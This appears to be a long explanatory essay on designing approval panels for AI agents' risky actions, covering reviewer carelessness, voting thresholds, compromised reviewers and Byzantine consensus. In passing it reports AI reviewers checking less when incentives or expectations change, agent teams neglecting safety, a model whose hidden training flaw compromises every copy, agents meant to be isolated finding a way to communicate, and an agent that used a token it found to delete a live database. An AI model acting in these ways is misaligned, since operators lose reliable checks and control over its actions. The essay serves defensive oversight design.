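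An operator can test how the voting rule affects a model by giving it the same proposals, some known to be harmful, under three different instructions: that it is the only reviewer, that it is one of three who must all approve, or that any one of three approvals is enough. Before voting, the model gives its probability that the action is harmful. If the probabilities stay the same but the model approves more often under unanimity, it is voting with the rule in mind. If the probabilities become less accurate, it may be checking less carefully. In the earlier case where H is 100 times C, the theory predicts that each reviewer on a 3-of-3 panel would approve 31% of harmful actions instead of 10%. A hundred harmful test actions under each instruction would be enough to detect a difference that large.

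If a model does vote this way, the operator can stop asking it for a vote. Each reviewer would report only what it found and its estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm, and software would turn those reports into approvals, refusals and vetoes. The operator would not need to tell the reviewers how many others there are or what threshold applies.

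## Whether more reviewers means less care from each

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful actions when working alone still misses 10% when colleagues review the same proposals. That may be too optimistic, because people often take less care over a decision they share. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term that covers two effects.

A reviewer in a group may feel that her vote won't be decisive, meaning that it won't change the outcome given how the others vote. How far this is true depends on the threshold and on the other reviewers. Another effect is social loafing, where people put less effort into a task because others share it. This depends mainly on how many people share the work and whether anyone can see how well each of them did it. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, one reviewer might read every line of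 a proposal but approve it against her own judgment because she thinks it will pass anyway, while another might take his vote seriously but leave most of the reading to his colleagues.

### When a vote seems not to matter

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people ten euros each to agree to the killing of healthy laboratory mice. (Laboratories would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, so the experiment saved some.) Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% agreed. Others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. Of these group members, 58.6% agreed, and none of their mice survived.

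People who thought their choice was likely to be decisive were much less likely to agree. Half of the group members thought there was more than a 10% chance that all seven others had refused, but at the observed rates the chance was only about 0.2%. In a second experiment, people chose between keeping ten euros and giving fifteen to a children's cancer charity. People in groups were again more selfish, and even more so when they chose a second time.

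The 1-of-8 rule in these groups accounts for almost all of the harm. If each of eight people independently agrees 46% of the time, at least one agrees in 99.3% of groups. Raising the individual rate to 58.6% increases this to 99.9%. Under an 8-of-8 rule, eight people who each agreed 58.6% of the time would all agree in 1.4% of groups. Unanimity would do worse than one person deciding alone at the 46% rate only if each member agreed more than about 91% of the time.

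Unanimity also removes the excuse that the harm will happen anyway, because a single refusal always prevents it. A reviewer could still assume that somebody else will refuse, a possibility Falk and colleagues did not test.

Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, tested groups whose members all wanted the right decision but also gained a little personally from voting against one option. A drug-approval committee is similar if each member fears blame for approving a drug that later proves harmful. Under majority rule, such a member can vote against a good drug and hope that enough colleagues vote for it. In the experiment, members exchanged messages about their evidence before voting. Under majority rule, 20% to 26% of members tended to report evidence for the option they gained by opposing, whether or not they had any, and then vote against it. Under unanimity,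 the estimated share was zero, because the group could choose that option only if every member voted for it. Groups also made the right decision more often under unanimity.

This supports requiring unanimous approval when a reviewer personally has more to lose by approving than by refusing. In many companies the reviewer has more to lose by refusing, since an engineer who blocks a deletion has to justify herself and holds up a colleague's work. One refusal is enough to stop the action, so each reviewer can hope that someone else will refuse. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

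Suppose every reviewer can see that an action is harmful, and each considers refusing a tenth as bad as letting the action go ahead. In the symmetric equilibrium, each reviewer is indifferent between refusing and approving, so the chance that all the others approve must be one tenth. With two reviewers, each therefore approves 10% of the time and both approve 1% of the time. With five, each approves 56% of the time and all five approve 5.6% of the time. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person contributes less in a larger group, but they typically don't find that the group as a whole fails more often. An operator can reduce the problem by making refusal easier, for example by letting a reviewer send a proposal back for another check without arguing her case.

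### Two people checking one machine

Effort is easier to measure than a sense of responsibility. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant and, among other tasks, check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some people worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's combined result counted.

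Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The pairs' lead was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that it mostly disappeared, as people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less.

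Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also measured how many of the automation's failures people found. People who shared the task each found 25% fewer than those working alone, and together the partners did no better than one person. In other pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment, each person checked about as well as someone working alone, and together the partners found more failures than one person.

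### How much carelessness cancels the benefit

In the running example, a single reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If two reviewers must both approve and each now misses a share *u*, independently of the other, the pair approves a share *u*² of harmful actions. The pair therefore approves more harmful actions than one careful reviewer would if *u* is above 31.6%, the square root of 0.1.

Correlated errors leave less room for carelessness. If the reviewers share one judgment 20% of the time, as in the earlier shared-judgment model, the break-even point is where

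0.2*u* + 0.8*u*² = 0.1

which gives a *u* of 25%. The same method works for other rules.

| Rule | Break-even miss rate, independent errors | Break-even miss rate, 20% shared judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| 2-of-2 | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 46.4% | 34.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 63.1% | 43.7% |

A majority vote leaves the least room for reviewers to become less careful. If sharing the work makes each reviewer miss twice as many harmful actions, a 2-of-3 rule stops no more of them than one careful person would.

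The drop Cymek measured would be enough to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Someone who catches 90% of harmful actions alone would catch 67.5% if she found 25% fewer, and miss 32.5%. Two such reviewers would both miss 10.6% if their errors were independent, and about 15% if they shared 20% of their judgments, compared with the 10% that one reviewer misses alone.

A larger unanimous panel can tolerate more carelessness from each reviewer, but it may also make each reviewer more careless. In 2004, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, calculated what would happen if each added person made everyone less reliable. As Cymek and colleagues describe the calculation, if each added person lowers reliability by about 15%, two or three people still do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse. The running example follows the same pattern if each added reviewer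 lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points.

| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Harmful actions each one misses | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 70% | 16.8% |

Reviewers can reach the break-even point by neglecting a minority of proposals. If each of two reviewers approves 24% of proposals without reading them and checks the rest as carefully as before, each misses 31.6% of harmful actions. The pair then stops no more harmful actions than one careful reviewer, but refuses 14.6% of safe ones, compared with 10% for the one reviewer. Even less neglect is enough for the 10,000-to-1 deletions. If each of three independent reviewers approves just over one proposal in ten without reading it, requiring all three to approve is no longer better than banning such deletions.

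### Checking after someone else

Many double checks happen in sequence, so the second person can see how good the first one is. Someone who has watched a colleague get nearly everything right has little reason to look hard for the rare mistake. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) started from the idea that people's effort depends on how reliable the rest of the system seems. *Sequential Human Redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) applied the same concern to sequential checks.

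A machine can have this effect too. *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off* (Reynolds, 2023) describes an experiment by Cymek's group in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some of them saw red marks that a robot had placed near possible defects. *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (Talking Logistics, 2023) reports that, of the five defects compared, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched for about as long, looked at about as much of each picture and said they felt responsible for the work. Approval software that records how long a reviewer had a proposal open would miss this kind of inattention.

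The robot could still be worth having, because its accuracy doesn't drop when a person is also checking. In this experiment, people missed 16% of the defects when working alone and 34% when working with the robot. If they miss 34% of whatever the robot overlooks, the two together do better than one person as long as the robot misses fewer than about 47% of defects. But the experiment may understate how much less careful people become. Cymek said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that the experiment's main limitation was the laboratory setting, where people know that someone is watching them.

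Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often requiring a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. In over 92% of those cases, the second nurse checked the dose after the first had shared information that could influence the second check. Only 36 doses, or 1%, had two independent checks. When a double check was required, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional double check, but nurses who ask for a second check may also be more careful in other ways.

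A randomised experiment gave a more favourable result. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two mistakes in a simulated emergency. Nurses working alone caught a wrong dose 9% of the time and a wrong vial 54% of the time, while pairs caught them 33% and 100% of the time. Two independent checkers, each as accurate as a nurse working alone, would catch about 17% and 79%, so there was no sign that working in pairs made each nurse less careful. But the study had only 43 pairs, and the simulation was a single unusual event with observers present. Someone approving an agent's routine requests is more like a nurse who double-checks thousands of correct doses on a busy ward.

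### Bolder behavior in those being checked

Adding a second check may change how people other than the reviewers behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan also argued that backups can encourage people to take larger risks. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and officials counted on the second to hold if the first failed. In January 1986 they launched in unusually cold weather, which made both seals less effective, and seven astronauts died.

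The running example assumes that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, whatever the approval rule. By Sagan's argument, this share could rise when people trust the panel. Requiring two independent reviewers to approve reduces wrongful approvals from 10% to 1%, so harm returns to its old level if the agent proposes ten times as many harmful actions. If the reviewers share 20% of their judgments, it takes about 3.6 times as many. A developer might allow that increase by skipping tests, or by giving the agent broader access because three people will look at each request.

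Some of this extra risk is deliberate and can be reasonable, since three independent approvals justify allowing actions that could do more harm than one approval would. But a company that lifts a ban for this reason is counting on the panel to offset the added risk before knowing whether it will. If the reviewers are careless or make the same mistakes, the company is worse off than if it had kept the ban and had no panel.

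AI agents could also become less careful when they expect someone to check their work. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a reasoning problem with a misleading answer planted in it, using background text from three datasets. When the prompt said that one auditor would correct any errors, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

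Accuracy fell in more of the combinations when the prompt said that several auditors had already agreed on the wrong answer, but this suggests conformity more than carelessness. Most of these models were about as accurate with an auditor as without one, but an operator can't assume that of every model. The operator can also avoid telling the agent that reviewers will check its proposals.

### Approval by reflex

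People can stop paying attention even when nobody shares the decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

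If all reviewers were like these testers and erred independently, we would need to require approval from 16 of them to miss as few harmful actions as one reviewer in the running example. Adding reviewers can also make the fatigue worse. If three employees who used to divide the requests must now all approve every one, each reviews three times as many.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the rate of wrongful approvals only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

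Engineers may be more careful with a live database than the testers were, since Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not working on their own projects. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that people can still be critical when asked about a larger decision.

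Other evidence suggests that approval prompts often fail in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear (some cases involved both). In a small survey reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and that repeated approval is therefore a poor sign that they trust the agent.

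Some people who approve actions automatically may still be watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This can work well for changes that are easy to undo, but an interruption would have come too late at PocketOS.

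### Whether AI reviewers ease off

No published experiment seems to have told AI reviewers on an approval panel that others would also vote and then measured how carefully they checked. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that AI teams lose efficiency as they grow. It takes its name from an early finding that people pull less hard on a rope in larger groups, but it presents the comparison as an analogy and does not claim that the models loaf. Several related experiments suggest that loafing is possible.

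An AI reviewer can check less when it expects fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the model that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo did not mention other reviewers to the model, but a model that knows another reviewer has already checked the work might also expect fewer errors.

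Lijo also shows mathematically that reducing effort can be rational. In this model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the chance of still missing it after *V* minutes of checking is *e*^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. A missed error costs *c* minutes of later work and a repaired one costs *R*. The worker does best to stop when the benefit of another minute of checking equals the cost of that minute, which happens when

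*q* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) = κ / (*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of drafts in which an error gets through, and the right side doesn't depend on *q*. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600, the worker stops checking when errors remain in about 0.85% of drafts. A second person who knows a colleague has already reached this level does best not to check at all, so the pair is exactly as reliable as one person. The operator can change this by increasing the penalty for the individual who misses an error.

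Incentives affect some AI models in a similar way. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave an agent a choice between earning a small reward for itself and spending points to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to check 98.9% of the time when checking took 0.15 points, but only 4.4% of the time when it took 0.40. Another version varied how much of the team's reward each agent received. Sol stopped checking almost exactly where it no longer benefited from doing so, while Claude Fable 5 still checked in 97.9% of the cases where it lost points by doing so. If reviewers split a team reward equally, each one's share shrinks as the panel grows, so some models might check less on a larger panel, though operators don't need to reward AI reviewers this way.

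Teams of agents can also neglect problems that fall outside anyone's assigned task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the lone agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system or to try to fix harm when they found it. In an analysis across several models, differences in testing, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the gap. But the gap varies a lot by task. With Mythos Preview, it was only three points when the agents built a news recommender.

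Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. Each agent in these teams had its own part to build, so the results apply more to panels of specialists than to panels whose members all judge the same question. On a specialist panel, someone should also be responsible for harms that no single specialty covers.

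The earlier test for strategic approval can also reveal loafing if the operator counts how many records each model opens before voting. A model is relying on the other reviewers if it opens fewer records and misses more harmful test actions when it expects them to check.

### Scoring each reviewer separately

The feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiment worked because people expected someone to look at their individual results. An operator can give reviewers the same expectation by scoring each of them on the harmful test actions described earlier. Human reviewers should know in advance about the tests and their individual scores. A single score for the panel would let each person rely on the others.

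Noticing that one reviewer has become careless takes far fewer tests than showing that a whole panel is safe. On a test of 20 harmful actions, a reviewer who still misses 10% of such actions has about a 4% chance of missing five or more, while one who now misses 30% has about a 76% chance. The test should also include safe actions, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

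If the scores show that two reviewers have each slipped past the break-even point, adding a third is probably the wrong response. The operator could instead have each reviewer check half of the proposals alone. Each would then have half as many to read and couldn't rely on someone else to do the checking.

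## Compromised reviewers and Byzantine consensus

A compromised reviewer may vote in any way, including to deceive, whereas a careless one is still trying to give the right answer. An attacker may have bribed a human reviewer or stolen her login, or training may have given an AI reviewer aims that its developer didn't intend. Test scores can't rule this out, because a compromised reviewer can vote correctly on every test. The operator therefore has to assume that at most some number f of the reviewers are compromised, and choose a voting threshold that works regardless of which ones they are and how they vote.

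### What each threshold withstands

Suppose a trusted program counts the votes of n reviewers and passes an action if at least k approve. If f compromised reviewers all approve a harmful action, they can't pass it alone if k is at least f + 1. If they all refuse to approve a safe action, the n − f honest reviewers can still pass it if k is at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 is no larger than n − f, so the panel needs at least 2f + 1 members.

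| Rule | Most compromised reviewers who can't approve alone | Most compromised reviewers who can't block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 |

For a panel of any given size, unanimity resists bad approvals best, but it lets one compromised reviewer block everything.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, described the same trade-off for a company that signs its checks digitally. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, the system is easy to misuse. If every executive must take part, any of them can paralyze the company. Shamir's solution splits the key into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing. (Padlocks are a poor substitute. A cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.)

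When k is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each executive holds one other point on the line. Any two executives can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. For higher thresholds, a polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, so that every key remains equally likely to anyone with fewer than k points.

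An operator could split the credential for deleting production volumes in this way. Unlike the token that the agent at PocketOS found, a split credential doesn't exist in usable form until k reviewers supply their pieces. The operator still has to trust the device that combines the pieces, because it briefly holds the whole key. Shamir's method also lets the operator issue new pieces regularly without changing the key. A thief can't combine old pieces with new ones, so f only has to be an upper limit on how many reviewers an attacker compromises between one set of pieces and the next.

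### When honest reviewers also make mistakes

The bounds guarantee only that compromised reviewers can't decide by themselves. An attacker can still succeed because honest reviewers sometimes make the mistake it wants. Suppose one reviewer in the running example is compromised, approving every harmful action and refusing every safe one, while the others err independently 10% of the time. Among the honest reviewers, a k-of-n rule then works like a (k − 1)-of-(n − 1) rule for harmful actions and a k-of-(n − 1) rule for safe ones.

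| Rule | Wrongful approval, all honest | Wrongful approval, one compromised | Wrongful refusal, all honest | Wrongful refusal, one compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 19% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 1% | 27.1% | 100% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.37% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 27.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 0.37% | 8.1% | 34.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 0.13% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

A 2-of-3 panel with one compromised member approves 19% of harmful actions, almost twice as many as one honest reviewer working alone. But an operator who relies on one reviewer can't be sure that reviewer is honest. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, a single reviewer approves 10.9% of harmful actions on average, a 2-of-3 panel 3.3% and a 3-of-3 panel 0.13%. The 2-of-3 panel approves fewer harmful actions than the single reviewer until that chance reaches about 44%.

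If one member is compromised and does as much damage as possible, no panel of three or four does better on the 10,000-to-1 deletions than a ban, which loses 0.99C per proposal. A 4-of-5 panel does better than a ban, with an expected loss of at most 0.71C, if the honest members err independently. If the four of them shared one judgment 20% of the time, as in the earlier model, the expected loss from wrongful approvals alone would be about 2.3C.

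### The Byzantine generals

So far, one trusted program has counted the votes. To avoid relying on a single program, the operator could run several on separate machines and require them to agree. But a compromised reviewer could then send "approve" to one program and "refuse" to another.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave this difficulty its name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals have surrounded a city and must agree on whether to attack or retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

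Three participants can't guarantee Byzantine consensus if one of them is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander is a reviewer and the lieutenants are two counters, A and B, that record its vote. The reviewer tells A "approve", and B tells A that the reviewer said "refuse". Either B is lying or the reviewer told them different things, and A receives the same messages in both cases. If B is lying, the reviewer is honest and A must record "approve". Since A can't tell the two cases apart, it must also record "approve" when the reviewer is the liar. By the same reasoning, B must record "refuse" if the reviewer told it "refuse". A lying reviewer can therefore leave two honest counters with different records. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one have often misled people, and refer readers to a formal proof.

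A third counter, C, solves the problem:

1. The reviewer sends a vote to A, B and C.
2. Each counter tells the other two which vote it received.
3. Each counter records the majority of the three votes it now has.

If the reviewer honestly votes to approve but C lies, A receives "approve" from the reviewer and B, and a false value from C. A and B both record "approve". If the reviewer lies instead, sending "approve" to A and B but "refuse" to C, the honest counters pass on what they received. All three then hold two approvals and one refusal, so they all record "approve".

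This takes four participants and nine messages for one vote. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants. With two traitors, the method needs seven participants and 156 messages per vote. If 3f participants were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f participants. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within, for example, ten minutes of each other.

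### Signatures, quorums and delay

Signatures remove much of the difficulty, because B can no longer misreport what the reviewer said. If A holds a signed approval and B holds a signed refusal from the same reviewer, they can compare them and see that the reviewer is compromised. Both can then apply a fixed rule, such as counting the vote as a refusal. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

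Their method assumes that a counter can determine when to stop waiting for messages, which requires a maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks. On the internet, a slow participant can look the same as a silent one. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* why this brings back the 3f + 1 requirement even with signatures. A system of n members must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of them, because the other f may never answer. But those f may be honest and merely slow, so f of the members who did answer could be compromised. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f compromised ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

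With 3f + 1 members, a decision takes effect once 2f + 1 of them support it. Such a group is called a quorum. Any two quorums share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member won't support two conflicting decisions, so only one of them can get a quorum. With four counters, any two groups of three share two counters, of which at most one is compromised.

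With three counters and a quorum of two, any two different quorums share only one counter. If that counter is compromised, it could support approval with one partner and refusal with the other. Requiring all three to agree prevents this, but then a single counter that doesn't respond can block every decision.

Computer scientists therefore separate safety from progress, which they usually call "liveness". Safety here means that honest members never act on conflicting decisions, and progress means that they eventually decide. Castro and Liskov's algorithm stays safe however slow the network becomes, provided no more than f members are compromised. It needs some limit on delays only to make progress. A few hours without a decision matters far more for an emergency restore than for the deletion of an old volume.

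Many approval panels don't need full Byzantine consensus. If the cloud provider checks for k valid signatures just before it deletes a volume, the provider is a trusted counter, and 2f + 1 reviewers are enough. The seven-reviewer design by He and Yu is similar. It doesn't run full Byzantine consensus, and they assume that nobody has compromised the reviewers, the program that counts the votes or the program that issues temporary credentials. Its requirement of four approvals out of seven would withstand up to three compromised reviewers by both bounds, except that a single compromised reviewer with a veto could block every action on protected resources.

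### Agreement on a wrong decision

Consensus ensures that honest members hold the same record, but that record may still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that their solution guarantees only that every processor uses the same values. Four counters could agree that Bybit's three executives had signed, even though all three had seen a false screen.

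The theory also assumes that honest members behave alike. Castro and Liskov require every member to be deterministic, so the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Honest reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, and most of a compromised reviewer's power comes from those disagreements. Lamport and colleagues set this problem aside by arguing that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. But deleting a live database is bad however the reviewers split. The two honest reviewers disagree on 18% of harmful actions and both wrongly approve another 1%, so the compromised 2-of-3 panel approves 19%.

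A voting rule that prevents f compromised reviewers from blocking an action with false objections also prevents f honest reviewers from blocking it with valid ones. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The lone module is mistaken in this example, but if it were right, the car would hit a person under the same rule.

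Checkable evidence can sometimes show whether a lone dissenting reviewer is lying or has noticed something important, which a vote count can't show. The operator could let any objection block the action once a second reviewer has confirmed the fact behind it. One compromised reviewer could then delay a safe action but not block it indefinitely, and an honest one could still stop a harmful action without winning a majority.

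### One fault, several compromised reviewers

All the bounds depend on f, and a single fault can compromise more than one reviewer. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so if training has left a hidden flaw in them, every copy has it. Four copies of one model meet the 3f + 1 requirement for tolerating one compromised member, but such a flaw would compromise all four.

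Different models can still depend on the same supplier, hosting service or administrator's password. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. They say that if someone may attack the system, this requires each member to run different software on a different operating system, with its own root password and its own administrator. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold if one flaw can affect more than f modules. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran the same software, while a fifth ran independently written software as a backup.

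The operator can estimate f by listing everything that reviewers share and counting how many reviewers each item could compromise. Suppose a panel of seven has three reviewers that use one developer's model, two that use another's, and two people. The first developer could compromise three votes, so f is at least 3, and only a threshold of four prevents those three from approving or blocking an action on their own. If five of the seven also sign in through the same login service, f is at least 5. Only a threshold of six or seven would prevent those five from approving an action on their own, and either threshold would let them block one.

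A fault shared by all the reviewers has a large effect even when compromise is unlikely. If each reviewer has a separate 1% chance of being compromised, a 3-of-3 panel approves 0.13% of harmful actions. If there is instead a 1% chance that one fault compromises all three, the panel approves 1.1%. For the 10,000-to-1 deletions, requiring unanimity is then better than a ban only if the chance of such a fault is below about 0.6%, even if the compromised panel treats safe actions normally.

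Reviewers who start out separate may also begin to coordinate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

### Byzantine designs for AI

deVadoss and Artzt propose running 3f + 1 AI modules side by side and acting only on an output that 2f + 1 of them support. Tolerating one faulty module therefore takes four modules and about four times the computation. They suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

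In one example with five modules, at most one of them faulty, deVadoss and Artzt would carry out an action after three or four approvals. Three are enough if a trusted program counts the votes. Without one, two groups of three could have only the faulty module in common, so the system needs four.

The larger difficulty is that the proposal relies on most modules being right. According to the proposal, systematically biased modules could also consistently agree on a bad decision. At the running example's error rates, a 3-of-4 quorum with one compromised module approves 2.8% of harmful actions, and a consensus protocol does not lower that figure. It would be better to use the protocol for the counters, which can all run the same simple calculation, and to set the reviewers' threshold separately.

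*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach consensus through conversation. Groups of agents tried to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, but an agreement was valid only if one of the honest agents had started with the chosen number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without traitors ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention traitors and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. Most failures occurred because the group ran out of time, and adding real traitors mainly led to the same kind of failure.

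Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that ordinary code could fix a similar problem. They ran 15 honest agents on a small Llama model alongside varying numbers of compromised ones. The honest agents often failed to agree, even when theory guaranteed that a suitable algorithm existed. In one set of ten runs with two compromised agents, they agreed only once. With a filter that removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before each agent saw them, they agreed in all ten. Here f is the number of compromised agents the filter is set to tolerate. The filter also worked when it was set to tolerate six and there were only four, two or none.

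Both experiments used small models, so stronger models might do much better. In Anand and Pappas's test, the compromised agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is most effective. Anand and Pappas note that a more sophisticated adversary could evade it. Even so, there is little reason to have language models negotiate a vote count when a short program can calculate it exactly.

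The filter wouldn't help a panel that votes yes or no, because removing one approval and one refusal leaves the margin unchanged. It could help if reviewers gave numerical risk estimates, because it would keep one extreme estimate from shifting the average far. But if four reviewers put the risk of a deletion below 1% and the fifth puts it at 95% after finding the live database, the filter removes the only estimate that accounts for that database.

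Other designs try to judge the content of messages. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) has some agents write answers while others score them independently, then combines the scores by a method that limits the influence of compromised scorers. This avoids relying on a leader, since several compromised leaders in a row could force the group to keep starting again. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent can't tell on its own which of its neighbors' messages to trust. Each agent rates the messages it receives, filters them and refines its answer over several rounds. The paper uses tasks with objectively verifiable answers, but an approval panel may not know whether a deletion was safe until after it has happened.

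### Dividing control instead of votes

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, count the agents who could each have prevented a harmful outcome. An arrangement provides oversight of degree m if, whenever harm occurs, at least m agents each had a point at which they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Degree m + 1 protects against m colluding agents, so degree two protects against a single rogue agent.

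When reviewers vote in turn, unanimity provides the highest possible degree, n, because each reviewer can always refuse. Every lower threshold provides degree zero. For example, if the first two reviewers approve a harmful action under a 2-of-3 rule, neither could have guaranteed stopping it, because if either had refused, the other two could still have approved it. This measure counts only harmful outcomes, so it ignores the main weakness of unanimity unless the designer lists a blocked action as a harm.

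The more useful lesson is that control doesn't have to take the form of votes. In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, six factories take turns dumping one load of waste each. Each factory can reach two of three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can send one load to each lake, and the other agent can then add at most two more to any lake. Either agent can therefore keep the fish alive whatever the other does, so the two agents provide oversight of degree two. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves degree m, some division among just m agents does too, and an efficient algorithm can find it.

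A database deletion could work the same way. One agent makes a backup that a second agent can't alter or delete, and the second agent decides whether to delete the volume. The company loses its data only if the first agent fails to make a usable backup and the second deletes the wrong volume.

The theory is a limited guide to approval panels. It covers agents that act in turn, not sealed simultaneous votes. It measures whether an agent could have prevented harm, but an agent with that power may not have recognized the danger. It also requires the agents to have truly separate control, which they can't have if the backups are on the same volume as the live database, as at PocketOS.
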